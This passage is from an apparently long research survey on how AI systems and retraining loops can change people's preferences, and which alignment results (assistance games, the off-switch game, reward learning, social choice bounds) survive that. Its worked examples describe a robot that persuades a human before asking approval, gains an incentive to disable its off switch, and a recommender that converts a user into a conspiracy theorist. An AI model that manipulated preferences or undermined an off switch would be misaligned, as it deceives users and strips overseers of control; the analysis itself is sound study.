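The experiment is weaker evidence about changing preferences than it seems. The simulated preferences moved only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round, so they kept most of their original direction throughout. A model repeatedly trained on the choices of someone who likes aeroplanes would end up producing mostly aeroplanes even if that person's preferences never changed. Wei and colleagues report that changing the speed of drift made little difference to the overall pattern.

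For the settings the researchers used, their formula also guarantees a single stable point only if users' choices make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data. They point out that the formula assumes the worst case, and the experiment stayed balanced when the share was 10%.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested only the half of the loop in which a model learns from approval. They trained two small language models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users, whose preferences stayed fixed. Disinformation in both models' election messages rose by a relative 22–27%. In social media posts, it rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5% for the other. The approval carried over to real people to some extent, since they chose one trained model's product descriptions over the original model's in 56%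 of 925 comparisons.

Retraining doesn't necessarily amplify a model's influence. In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) analyse writers who each have a preferred style but also adapt to a shared model. If all writers adapt equally strongly, their styles end up closer together than their preferred styles are, by the same amount whether or not the developer retrains the model on their text. Retraining changes only the style they converge towards. By the paper's formulas, that style becomes the average of the writers' preferred styles, whereas a fixed model keeps pulling them towards its original style.

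The main difference from the two-answer example is that Thejaswi and colleagues' model reproduces the average of its data, much like a tilt of 1, while reward training can exaggerate it. Their theory is about style, though, and writers may hold on to their political or moral views more firmly than to stylistic habits such as punctuation.

### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that the feedback loop between people and language models will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The population locks itself in by mistaking its own opinions for independent evidence, whereas an assistant can lock in a single user's preferences by protecting them.

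In their formal model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, everyone takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement. People tell the AI their current estimates and how sure they are, and the AI combines these reports and sends everyone the result.

The trouble is double counting. A person's estimate already includes what the AI told them earlier, but the AI treats it as new evidence. The person makes the same mistake about the AI's answer, which includes their own earlier estimate. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's report and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. With N participants, including the AI, a round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by

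(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this number is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges to the truth. If it is greater than 1, the old evidence gains weight faster than new measurements can correct it, and the group becomes increasingly certain of a wrong answer. Which wrong answer depends on chance errors in the early rounds. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

For a million users, weights just above 0.001 would be enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding that lock-in is almost inevitable, because people may put less trust in each opinion as the group grows. Lock-in also depends on how the AI combines reports. If it averaged people's confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves, whatever the size of the group.

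*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) supports the double-counting mechanism in a simulation. Language models trained to give less weight to repeated reports had 65–91% lower error on three measures of feedback. But the simulation, like the formal model, is about facts, and preferences have no true value that a population could get wrong. The closest equivalent to a factual error would be people becoming strongly attached to an early, accidental majority view that they would not have held without the AI.

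### Simulated people behave like the model that plays them

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all running on GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model. The agents began with opinions taken from Reddit on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, they consulted an "authority", running on the same model, which had summarised all their opinions. The agents ended up clustered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1 on every topic. Their average on the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

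A growing majority could produce this result, but so could GPT-4.1-Nano's own opinion of Ginsburg. Later simulations make the second explanation hard to dismiss:

- *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that agents usually reach a consensus, but that it depends very little on their starting opinions.
- *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) found that agents played by Meta's Llama mostly drifted towards agreeing with a statement, while agents played by Google's Gemma stayed evenly split between the two extremes.
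- In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), disagreement started at 0.47. After 20 rounds it had fallen to 0.08 among agents played by Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only to 0.36 among those played by Claude Sonnet 5.

The effect can even reverse direction. In the simulated groups of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a language model instructed to be neutral pulled opinions towards the middle. These simulations can show that a mechanism is possible, but they are poor evidence of what a human population would do.

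### Evidence from real conversations

To look for the loop in real life, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's models on a public website, mostly from 2023 and early 2024. After removing messages that seemed automated, they used language models to list the concepts in each conversation. They arranged 5.4 million concepts in a tree, with broad categories at the top and specific ideas at the bottom. Their main measure, lineage diversity, is high when two randomly chosen concepts share only a broad category. The main analysis covers the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

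The researchers first tested whether diversity fell over time. They found a statistically significant fall among GPT-4 users and a statistically significant rise among GPT-3.5 users. They then tested whether the trend turned downwards when OpenAI replaced older versions with newer ones, presumably trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, it did at all three switches they could test, although other measures gave mixed results for one of the switches.

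A further analysis followed the heaviest users individually and controlled for language, date, conversation length and other factors. Diversity was lower after version changes on all six measures, but significantly so on only two. On the main measure, with data from 181 people, the p-value was 0.07.

Qiu and colleagues call this the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs, but they also call it preliminary, which seems more accurate. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, and people may use it for different tasks. To show that retraining on users' data matters, researchers would need to compare it with a similar update that left out those data. There were also only three switches, and other events around the same dates could have affected the trend.

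The measure is also a poor proxy for preferences, because it records only which subjects come up in people's messages. Two people can discuss abortion while holding opposite views on it. Measured diversity could therefore fall without anyone changing their mind, or stay the same while everyone came to agree.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how people phrased their requests in about 140,000 WildChat sessions. Users settled into habits within a handful of sessions, which suggests that some narrowing comes from ordinary experience with a tool. Qiu and colleagues tried to adjust for this in their analysis of individual users. When people switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started to experiment again. This doesn't contradict the lock-in results, which concern subject matter and version updates rather than phrasing and moves to a stronger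 model. It does show that people's behaviour can become more varied with a new model as well as less, though Zhu and colleagues also make no causal claims.

### Are answers and opinions becoming more alike?

If different companies' models give similar answers, people who use different assistants may still shift in the same direction, and those shifts won't cancel out in a population's average. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests and found that they often gave very similar responses, sometimes sharing long phrases.

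Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, think much of this similarity comes from answering the same question. The original paper compared the models' responses with responses to unrelated requests, which are bound to be less alike. Its best-known example was that metaphors about time fell into just two clusters, which the reanalysis contradicts in several ways. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that different prompts reliably make responses more varied. Some similarity remained unexplained, and they don't claim to have settled whether the hivemind is real.

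Similar answers from many models at one point in time also don't show that a loop exists, since companies train their models on much of the same text. Evidence of a loop would have to show the answers growing more alike as developers retrain on their users' ratings.

The clearest changes in people so far are in their wording. Thejaswi and colleagues cite several large studies that found words typical of language models becoming more common in scientific articles. Chatbots may have written some of that text, so the increase doesn't establish that scientists' own style has changed, let alone their opinions.

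A developer could test the whole loop by randomly dividing its users into several separate populations, each with its own model. It would retrain some of the models, each only on its own population's ratings, and never retrain the others. If the loop amplifies small early majorities, the populations with retrained models should drift further apart in their opinions than the populations without them. The developer would have to measure those opinions with surveys outside the chatbot, because ratings alone can't separate a change in the users from a change in the answers they were shown.

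## Which alignment results still hold when preferences can be changed

A theorem stays true when people change their minds. If 60 of 100 people prefer A to B, majority rule applied to those preferences picks A, and that remains true even if a chatbot later changes what they prefer. But providing A may then no longer serve them. Alignment researchers often prove that a system does well by some set of preferences, then recommend the system because they take this to be good for people. The recommendation works only if those preferences are still the right standard after the system has acted. Kanwal and Tran object that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, it can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they want.

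### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the robot a reason to learn the function and the human a reason to teach it. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game.

In one example, the human makes two office supplies while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human working alone would make two staples. But a robot that saw this might conclude that the human much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less, a robot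 that expects the human to be teaching it can infer that they barely care which they get and make 50 of each, worth 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

The definition assumes fixed preferences by calling θ a "static" parameter. Suppose instead that the robot could persuade the human to care only about paperclips. Ninety paperclips would then be worth 90 by the human's new preferences and 44.1 by the old ones. A robot judged by the new preferences would score higher by persuading the human than by learning what the human already wants.

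Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that finding the best joint strategy reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, in which the robot needs to track only the current situation and its beliefs about θ. Carroll and colleagues showed that a designer can do something similar when θ changes, by rewriting a problem with changing rewards as an ordinary one. But the designer must first decide which θ counts, and the assistance game doesn't help with that decision.

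Later researchers have mostly kept the assumption. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) both describe a robot learning an objective the human already has. An exception is *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), which studies robots that plan around how people learn. One question was whether a robot arm would change which tray a person wanted to put an object on. The arm's objective was only to finish the task with little assistance, so any such influence would be a side effect.

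### The off-switch game

Assistance games became important in AI safety partly because they give a machine a reason to let people turn it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can carry out a plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide.

As an invented example, suppose the robot thinks the plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks, a rational human allows the plan only when it is good, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. The researchers prove that asking is always the best option if the human is rational and the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

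This result depends on the plan's value being fixed before the robot moves. Suppose the robot can also persuade the human, who will then value the plan at 10 whatever they thought of it before.

| Robot's choice | Value by the human's preferences when deciding | Value by the human's original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 4 | 4 |
| Ask | 8 | 8 |
| Persuade, then ask | 10 | 4 |

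A robot scored by the human's preferences at the time of the decision will persuade the human to favor its plan before asking for approval. The human can still press the off switch but never wants to, so the robot's deference no longer protects them from plans they would originally have rejected.

Scoring by original preferences removes this reason to persuade, but can give the robot a reason to disable the switch. Suppose the robot correctly learned yesterday that the plan was worth 10 to the human, who has since changed their mind without the robot's influence. The human will now press the switch, so by yesterday's preferences, asking is worth 0 and acting without asking is worth 10. The original paper covers a similar case, in which a robot that is certain of the human's preferences should ask only if the human never makes mistakes. Its example is a self-driving car that shouldn't offer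 an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. A robot that scores everything by old preferences would treat an adult's change of mind as a mistake, much as the car treats the toddler's use of the switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues present the game as a simplification, and they expected its central lesson, that machines should be uncertain about what people want, to carry over to settings with deception and coercion. It does carry over if the robot is uncertain about something it can't change. This condition is hard to guarantee when the robot is learning a person's preferences.

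### Learning that a machine can steer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while also trying to score well on it. In its example, a child can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer decides the career. Banking gives a reward of 10 if it is the chosen career, and medicine gives 1.

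A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent's actions can reveal it but not change it. Write h for everything the agent has done and seen, and μ for a possible environment. The process is uninfluenceable if its conclusions take the form

P(R | h) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

A process is *unriggable* if the agent's choice of policy makes no difference, on average, to the reward function it ends up with. What the child knows about the parents determines which kind of process this is:

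- **The parents always agree.** Asking either one reveals the same fact, so the process is uninfluenceable.
- **Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other.** The child can't favour banking by choosing whom to ask, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the choice of parent decides the career, so it isn't uninfluenceable.
- **The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor".** The child picks a career by picking a parent, so the process is riggable.

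Being unriggable isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that plays a colour chosen by coin toss and is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal so that it is rewarded for losing. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the average reward function doesn't change. The program reverses the goal because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

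Riggable processes can lead to worse behaviour. Suppose the child knows that the parents will disagree, and that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career follows. The child still asks her, because that scores 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father would lead to medicine and score 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both the banker's reward function (10 instead of 9) and the doctor's (1 instead of 0). The paper's main theorem is that a process is riggable exactly when its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy is certain to give up reward in this way, according to every reward function the process might learn.

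The researchers also trained a simple agent in a grid world where both parents would have said "doctor", and it learned not to ask them. Without an answer, it gave each career equal weight and went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own estimate, but −0.1 under the reward function it would have learned by asking.

These theorems don't assume that human feedback is fixed, so they still hold when preferences can be changed. They also help classify the objectives for Bob, the user whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Learning his reward function from his final mental state is riggable, because the recommender affects that state. Learning it from his mental state before the recommender acts is uninfluenceable, because the recommender's later actions can't change what he wanted then.

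But that second method is the initial reward objective, which can lock in a bad preference. It also lets the system change the person, because an uninfluenceable process protects the system's objective rather than the person. In the example of Derek, an assistant turns him into an unhappy poet because he once wanted to be one.

Armstrong and colleagues show that designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the reward function it would have learned under some default policy. They also concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A chatbot that developers keep retraining on its users' ratings seems to be such a process.

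### Harsanyi and Arrow

With many principals, a designer also has to decide how to combine their preferences. The best-known argument for adding them up comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Suppose that each person's preferences between risky prospects obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and so do society's. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every person is. Then society's utility must have the form

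W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b

The indifference condition means that W can depend only on individual utilities. Under the expected-utility axioms, an even chance of two prospects has a utility halfway between theirs, both for each person and for society. W must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

Alignment researchers still rely on Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites it to justify considering only weighted sums when an AI system's decisions affect several people. Even when preferences are fixed, scholars dispute whether the theorem supports utilitarianism. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2016) reports that the economist Amartya Sen considered Harsanyi's theorems hardly relevant to social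 ethics. A common worry is that utilities inferred from choices between gambles need not measure how well off people are. Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the theorem by starting from a utilitarian ranking of riskless options and extending it to lotteries.

Preference change adds the problem of choosing which utilities to sum. In the earlier example of a hundred people, a round of A is worth 36 and a round of B is worth 32 by their original preferences. After the system converts 20 people, A is worth 24 and B is worth 48. Both calculations fit Harsanyi's formula.

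A designer could count each person's earlier and later selves as separate principals and add up all 200 utilities. With equal weights, B totals 80 and A totals 60. A comes out ahead only if the earlier selves count more than six times as much as the later ones, and the theorem doesn't specify the weights. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of individuals, but here the system's actions help determine which later selves exist.

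Arrow's theorem is less affected by preference change because it is a negative result. It shows that no voting rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, and letting preferences change doesn't create one. The theorem also covers rules that take past votes into account. If the past votes are held fixed, such a rule still turns voters' current preferences into a ranking, so Arrow's proof applies to it.

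Preference change does alter the meaning of one familiar way around Arrow's theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow required a rule to handle many profiles because the designer has to choose it before learning what people want. When more is known in advance, fewer profiles are possible, and some rules may then meet the remaining conditions. Majority rule, for example, avoids cycles when preferences are single-peaked. But a system that can shape preferences could make them single-peaked. Majority rule would then avoid cycles, but the theorem provides no way to tell whether people reached those preferences through good discussion or manipulation.

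### Guarantees for pooled feedback

Newer results concern how well a model can serve people on average if its developers see only people's comparisons between answers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person values each answer between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A parameter β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. If β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

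Comparisons lose information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose 30% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 70% value A at 0 and B at 0.3. With β at 5, B wins about 57% of comparisons. But A has an average value of 0.30 and B has 0.21, so the best average is 1.43 times that of a model that always gives the more popular answer.

Gölz and colleagues call this factor distortion, and judge a method by its worst case. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

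(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

For β = 5 this is about 2.53, so in the worst case people get 39% of the best possible average utility. Standard reward learning does worse. For large β, its worst-case distortion is at least about β, which is twice the minimum, and a penalty for drifting from the original model can make that distortion grow exponentially.

An alternative called Nash learning achieves the minimum. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes finding a policy whose answers a randomly chosen person would prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, the policy always gives that answer. In a cycle like that of the three voters who rank A, B and C in rotation, it gives each answer a third of the time.

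*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to many overlapping groups of users at once by letting the model answer different groups differently. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

Both papers assume a fixed distribution of utilities, and Brodkey and colleagues also assume that the people who provide the training data come from the population that will use the model. Their guarantees still hold for that distribution. But if the model changes its users, low distortion is weak evidence that it serves them. In the hundred-person example, always providing B has a distortion of 36/32 = 1.125 by people's original preferences. After the conversions, it has a distortion of 1, the best any single option can achieve.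 Because distortion is a ratio, it also wouldn't change if a chatbot left everyone half as satisfied with every possible answer.

A method with a better guarantee can also change people faster. In the earlier retraining example, a moderate tilt towards the majority raised its share from 55% to 75% in ten rounds. Nash learning without a penalty always gives the majority's answer, so if people drifted at the same rate, the share would reach 95%. (Standard reward learning without a penalty would do the same.)

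One reply, based on an argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues described in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, is that ratings measure whether an answer meets the standards for a certain kind of task, rather than what users want. If so, a model can keep meeting those standards while its users' preferences change. But the distortion bounds would then apply to how well the model meets the standards, and would no longer show that users are better off.

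### What agreement between models can show

More feedback seems to help in models of one person, a group and a population. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot's gain from asking to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. A voting rule can respect every unanimous preference if it has everyone's ranking, but may fail to if it has only some of the rankings. The error in Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons.

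The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic argument for trusting such agreement in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). No model of a complicated system can be fully general, realistic and precise at once, so Levins recommended building several that simplify in different ways. If they all lead to the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised this argument in 1993. If one of the models is known to be true, anything they all imply must also be true. But if every model is false, it isn't clear why their agreement should be evidence about the world, since it may come from something they have in common. Orzack and Sober also questioned what it means for models to be independent, because models of the same system usually have a lot in common.

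The philosopher Michael Weisberg replied in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that the aim is to find out what the agreeing models share. In many models of predators and prey, a poison that kills both species increases the prey's share of the total. Researchers can look for the structure that produces this result in every model, then claim that if a real population has that structure and nothing else interferes, the poison will have the same effect. Evidence that real populations have the structure supports the prediction.

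Agreement between the alignment models supports the conditional claim that more feedback helps if collecting and using it doesn't change what people want. It suggests that the benefit of feedback doesn't depend on the number of principals or on one kind of mathematics. It isn't evidence that the condition holds, because all the models assume it. The models may also be less independent than they look. For example, the off-switch paper's model of human error uses the same logistic curve as Bradley-Terry.

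Suppose a developer is 60% sure that preferences are stable enough for these models to apply, and thinks that more feedback has a 30% chance of helping if they aren't. If the models agree, the developer could become certain that more feedback helps when preferences are stable. But however many such models agree, the developer's overall confidence that more feedback helps can't exceed 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 72%.

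The same criticism applies to the models that drop the assumption of fixed preferences. Carroll and colleagues' model of one user, the social choice MDP and the retraining loops can all give a system an incentive to change people's preferences. But in the examples where this happens, the modelers assumed that the system could change preferences easily and score better as a result. The agreement among the models supports the claim that the incentive exists under those conditions, but experiments are needed to show how often the conditions hold.

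### When the assumption may be harmless

The fixed-preference assumption may be harmless when a system's influence on preferences is small or slow compared with the decision it has to make, just as engineers can often ignore air resistance. Someone who asks an assistant to book a train won't usually want a different destination by the time it finishes. Even eight weeks with a chatbot that secretly argued against people's views on one policy shifted those views by only 0.034 standard deviations.

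This reply works well for the off-switch game. Suppose persuasion can raise the plan's value to the human by at most 0.5. A plan worth −20 is then worth at most −19.5, so the human still rejects it. The robot may gain a little by persuading, but the human allows the same plans as before.

Distortion bounds also hold approximately when preferences change slightly. Suppose a method guarantees a distortion of at most 2.53 under the old utilities, and every person's utility for every answer then changes by at most 0.01. Under the new utilities, the average utility of the model's answers is at most 0.014 below what the same guarantee would require.

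Results that depend on who has a majority are more fragile. If 51 of 100 people prefer A to B, converting two of them to B changes the winner. Small changes can also add up, as they did over ten rounds in the retraining example.

The comparison with friction is also weak because engineers can expect friction to stay much the same after they measure it, whereas training favors whatever raises a system's score. If a few kinds of influence raise the score, training will tend to produce them. An average effect measured in a system with no such incentive, like the chatbot in the eight-week experiment, may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a system that has one.

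### Stable tastes underneath

George Stigler and Gary Becker defended the assumption more boldly in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They argued that economists should treat tastes as if they were stable over time and similar between people, and explain behaviour by changes in people's circumstances, including prices, knowledge and skills. They admitted that this can't be proved directly, and justified it by how much behaviour it can explain.

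One of their examples is a person who listens to more music the more they have already heard. In their account, people value music *appreciation*, which they produce from listening time and a stock of experience:

appreciation = f(listening time, experience)

Suppose an hour of opera gives a beginner one unit of enjoyment and an experienced listener three, while an hour of television gives each of them two. Both want as much enjoyment as they can get, so the beginner picks television and the experienced listener picks opera. A recommender that introduces someone to opera has improved their ability to get what they always wanted, and it would be a mistake to penalise the recommender for changing their choices.

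If Stigler and Becker are right, the static θ of the assistance game could describe these underlying tastes, with experience as part of the changing world. The off-switch result would also hold again. A plan that is bad by the human's underlying tastes stays bad after the robot has talked them into it, so the robot gains nothing by misleading them.

The underlying tastes are hard to identify. Reward learning from choices would show only that the listener used to prefer television and now prefers opera, which fits either a change in taste or a growth in skill. The theory can also be used to defend changes that many people would reject. For example, one could argue that Bob has merely acquired the experience needed to enjoy conspiracy theories. If his stable taste is for enjoyment, and his ratings measure it, then converting him is worth 100 over three steps and leaving him alone is worth 30,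 just as under the real-time reward objective.

A system can't tell from Bob's ratings that the videos are false or that he cares whether they are. It would need to know both to conclude that he has a stable taste for the truth and rates the videos highly only because he believes them. That conclusion would explain why the system should leave him alone but might nudge Diana, the tired user who comes to enjoy exercise.

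The two replies therefore rescue different results:

| Result | If influence is small or slow | If underlying tastes are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Nearly holds for short tasks | Holds if the robot can learn the underlying tastes |
| Off-switch game | Holds if persuasion can't turn a bad plan into one the human accepts | Holds if the human judges plans accurately by those tastes |
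| Uninfluenceable learning | Learning from current ratings is still riggable, though rigging may gain little | Possible if the process learns those tastes and ignores shifts in ratings |
| Harsanyi's theorem | Earlier and later utilities give similar sums | There is one set of utilities to add up |
| Arrow's theorem | Needs no rescue | Needs no rescue |
| Distortion bounds | Nearly hold for average utility, but the majority's choice can flip | Hold if people's comparisons reflect those tastes |

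## Proposed repairs for one person, a group and a population

If designers can't assume that an AI system's influence is negligible, or that people's underlying tastes are stable, they have to decide which preference changes the system should be allowed to cause. Researchers have proposed several ways to decide, mostly for a single user.

### Comparing with life without the system

Two of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare use the preferences a person would have had if the system had always done nothing, a policy written π₀. The natural-shift objective scores each step by those preferences, whatever the person actually wants at the time:

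sum over t and θ of P(θₜ = θ | π₀) × R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ)

Like real-time reward, the constrained objective scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step, but it allows only policies under which those preferences follow the same path as under π₀.

Under both objectives, the AI leaves Bob alone if he starts in his natural state. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it avoids locking him in, since he would recover on his own after one step. Under the natural-shift objective, it shows him one last video and then stops, which scores 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 over three steps. The video delays his recovery, so he hates being left alone at the second step, but this doesn't lower the score because he would have recovered by then without the video. Under the constrained objective, the AI shows him nothing, because even one video would change how his preferences develop.

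The two objectives also differ for Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate being one. If left alone, he would keep wanting to be a poet, so under the natural-shift objective the AI still makes him an unhappy poet. The constraint rules this out, because becoming a poet would change what he wants.

Neither objective allows the trainer to nudge Diana, even though she would stay tired without the nudge. Carroll and colleagues accept that both objectives rule out improving people's preferences beyond how they would develop naturally. In most of their examples, doing nothing is the only optimal policy under the constrained objective.

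In a group, the natural-shift objective removes the reward for converting voters. In the hundred-person example, it scores every round by the original 60–40 split, so three rounds of A are worth 108 and three rounds of B are worth 96. The objective also keeps the card club from ever trying dancing.

The constraint can stop a group from getting what nearly everyone already wants. Suppose 90 of 100 people want B, and providing B would make the other ten want it too. The constraint then forbids B in every round except the last, because providing it would move those ten people's preferences off their natural path.

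Kanwal and Tran propose a looser version, which they call bounded influence, that limits how far a person's preferences may move from a baseline, both at each step and in total. Their formula compares the person's expected preferences with and without the system, which can hide large effects. A chatbot with an even chance of pushing someone far to the left or just as far to the right would have a measured influence of zero. The constrained objective would detect this influence because it compares the full range of possible outcomes.

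A limit on preference change for each person also isn't enough for a population, because small shifts in the same direction don't cancel out in the average. A developer would need a separate, lower limit for the average, and probably another for the spread of opinions.

### What "without the system" means

Without their assistant, a user might switch to another assistant, use a search engine or ask a friend, and each would influence them differently. Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on the setting, and they suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. A similar baseline could let Diana's trainer do whatever a good human trainer would do.

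Researchers can withhold an AI system from a few people in a society that already uses it, but those people still live among its users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant directly shifts its users' opinions by 0.03 standard deviations, and shifts the opinions of both users and non-users by another 0.05 through conversations and news coverage. Comparing users with non-users would show an effect of 0.03, although the total effect on users is 0.08. Comparing entire towns with and without the assistant would capture more of the total effect, but the towns without it would still share national media with everyone else.

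A society's existing path may also be a bad standard. Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when people's current preferences are connected with discrimination, addiction or violence. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) uses the rejection of slavery as an example of moral progress that a model containing only preferences would represent as an arbitrary change. A system required to keep a slave-owning society on its existing path would not be allowed to help persuade anyone that slavery was wrong.

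Whoever picks the baseline therefore decides which changes count as caused by the system. A single user could choose their own baseline, but for a society the choice would probably fall to the developer or a regulator.

### Asking every version of a person

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective of their own, ParetoUD, which permits influence if every version of the person would be at least as well off by their own ratings. Let V_θ(π) be the expected total reward from policy π when mental state θ scores every step. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

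V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

ParetoUD then looks for a Pareto efficient policy among those that meet this condition, meaning that no other such policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

Natural Bob rates each conspiracy video 110 points lower than doing nothing, so any policy that shows him one fails ParetoUD. Suppose the system could also show him football highlights, which natural Bob rates at 12 and converted Bob at −50. They rate being left alone at 10 and −100, so both prefer the highlights, which therefore pass. Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so ParetoUD rules out nudging her too.

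Doing nothing always passes the test, and Kanwal and Tran expect it to be the recommendation in many real situations. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that if no useful policy passes, the designer may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

The word "reachable" causes another difficulty. If an assistant could brainwash someone into hating all help, that version of them would have a veto over any help, even if the assistant never brainwashed them. A more persuasive system would therefore face more vetoes. A version the person aspires to become would have no say if the system could do nothing to bring it about.

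Carroll and colleagues define ParetoUD for one person, but it extends easily to groups. Suppose a system serves n people, each with k reachable mental states, and that in each state a person judges a policy only by how they themselves fare. A policy then needs up to n × k approvals. Adding another person can remove policies from the permitted set but never add any, so doing nothing is more likely to be the only permitted option as the group grows.

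The next table shows how quickly this can happen if each person has two possible states and each state has a 99% chance of approving a policy, independently of the others.

| People served | Approvals needed | Chance that the policy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 98% |
| 5 | 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 200 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | About 2 in a billion |

Real people's approvals would be correlated, which would usually raise these chances. But one version of one person is enough to block a policy if that version is sure to object.

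In other cases the test is too easy. If doing nothing means that nobody in the hundred-person example gets either option, then always providing A and always providing B both pass, because nobody loses anything. Sending messages that convert people to B also passes. The outcome again depends on the baseline. If the group already has A, replacing it with B fails because anyone who wants A would lose.

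The messages pass because people's reward functions rate A and B, but not whether a machine should change their minds. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model and suggest letting reward functions rate preference changes directly.

A designer could make the test easier to pass for a population by treating society as a single user whose θ stands for everyone's combined preferences. The system would then need approval only under each of the k combined states, but a minority outvoted in all of them would lose its veto. Requiring approval from only 95% of people would have a similar effect. Both options require someone to decide whose objections the system may ignore.

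### Giving some preferences special authority

Another approach is to choose one set of preferences, θ*, and use it to score everything. Carroll and colleagues call this the privileged reward objective. The usual candidates are the preferences a person would have if they were better informed or less biased, or had thought for longer.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that this partly works when people are learning facts or finding out what they enjoy. It doesn't help when someone takes up a new way of life and comes to value different things, because neither set of preferences is better informed. Edelman and colleagues add that deciding what counts as "full information" requires a judgement about what is good for people, which their preferences can't supply. Derek would also still become an unhappy poet if, on reflection, he wanted to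 be one.

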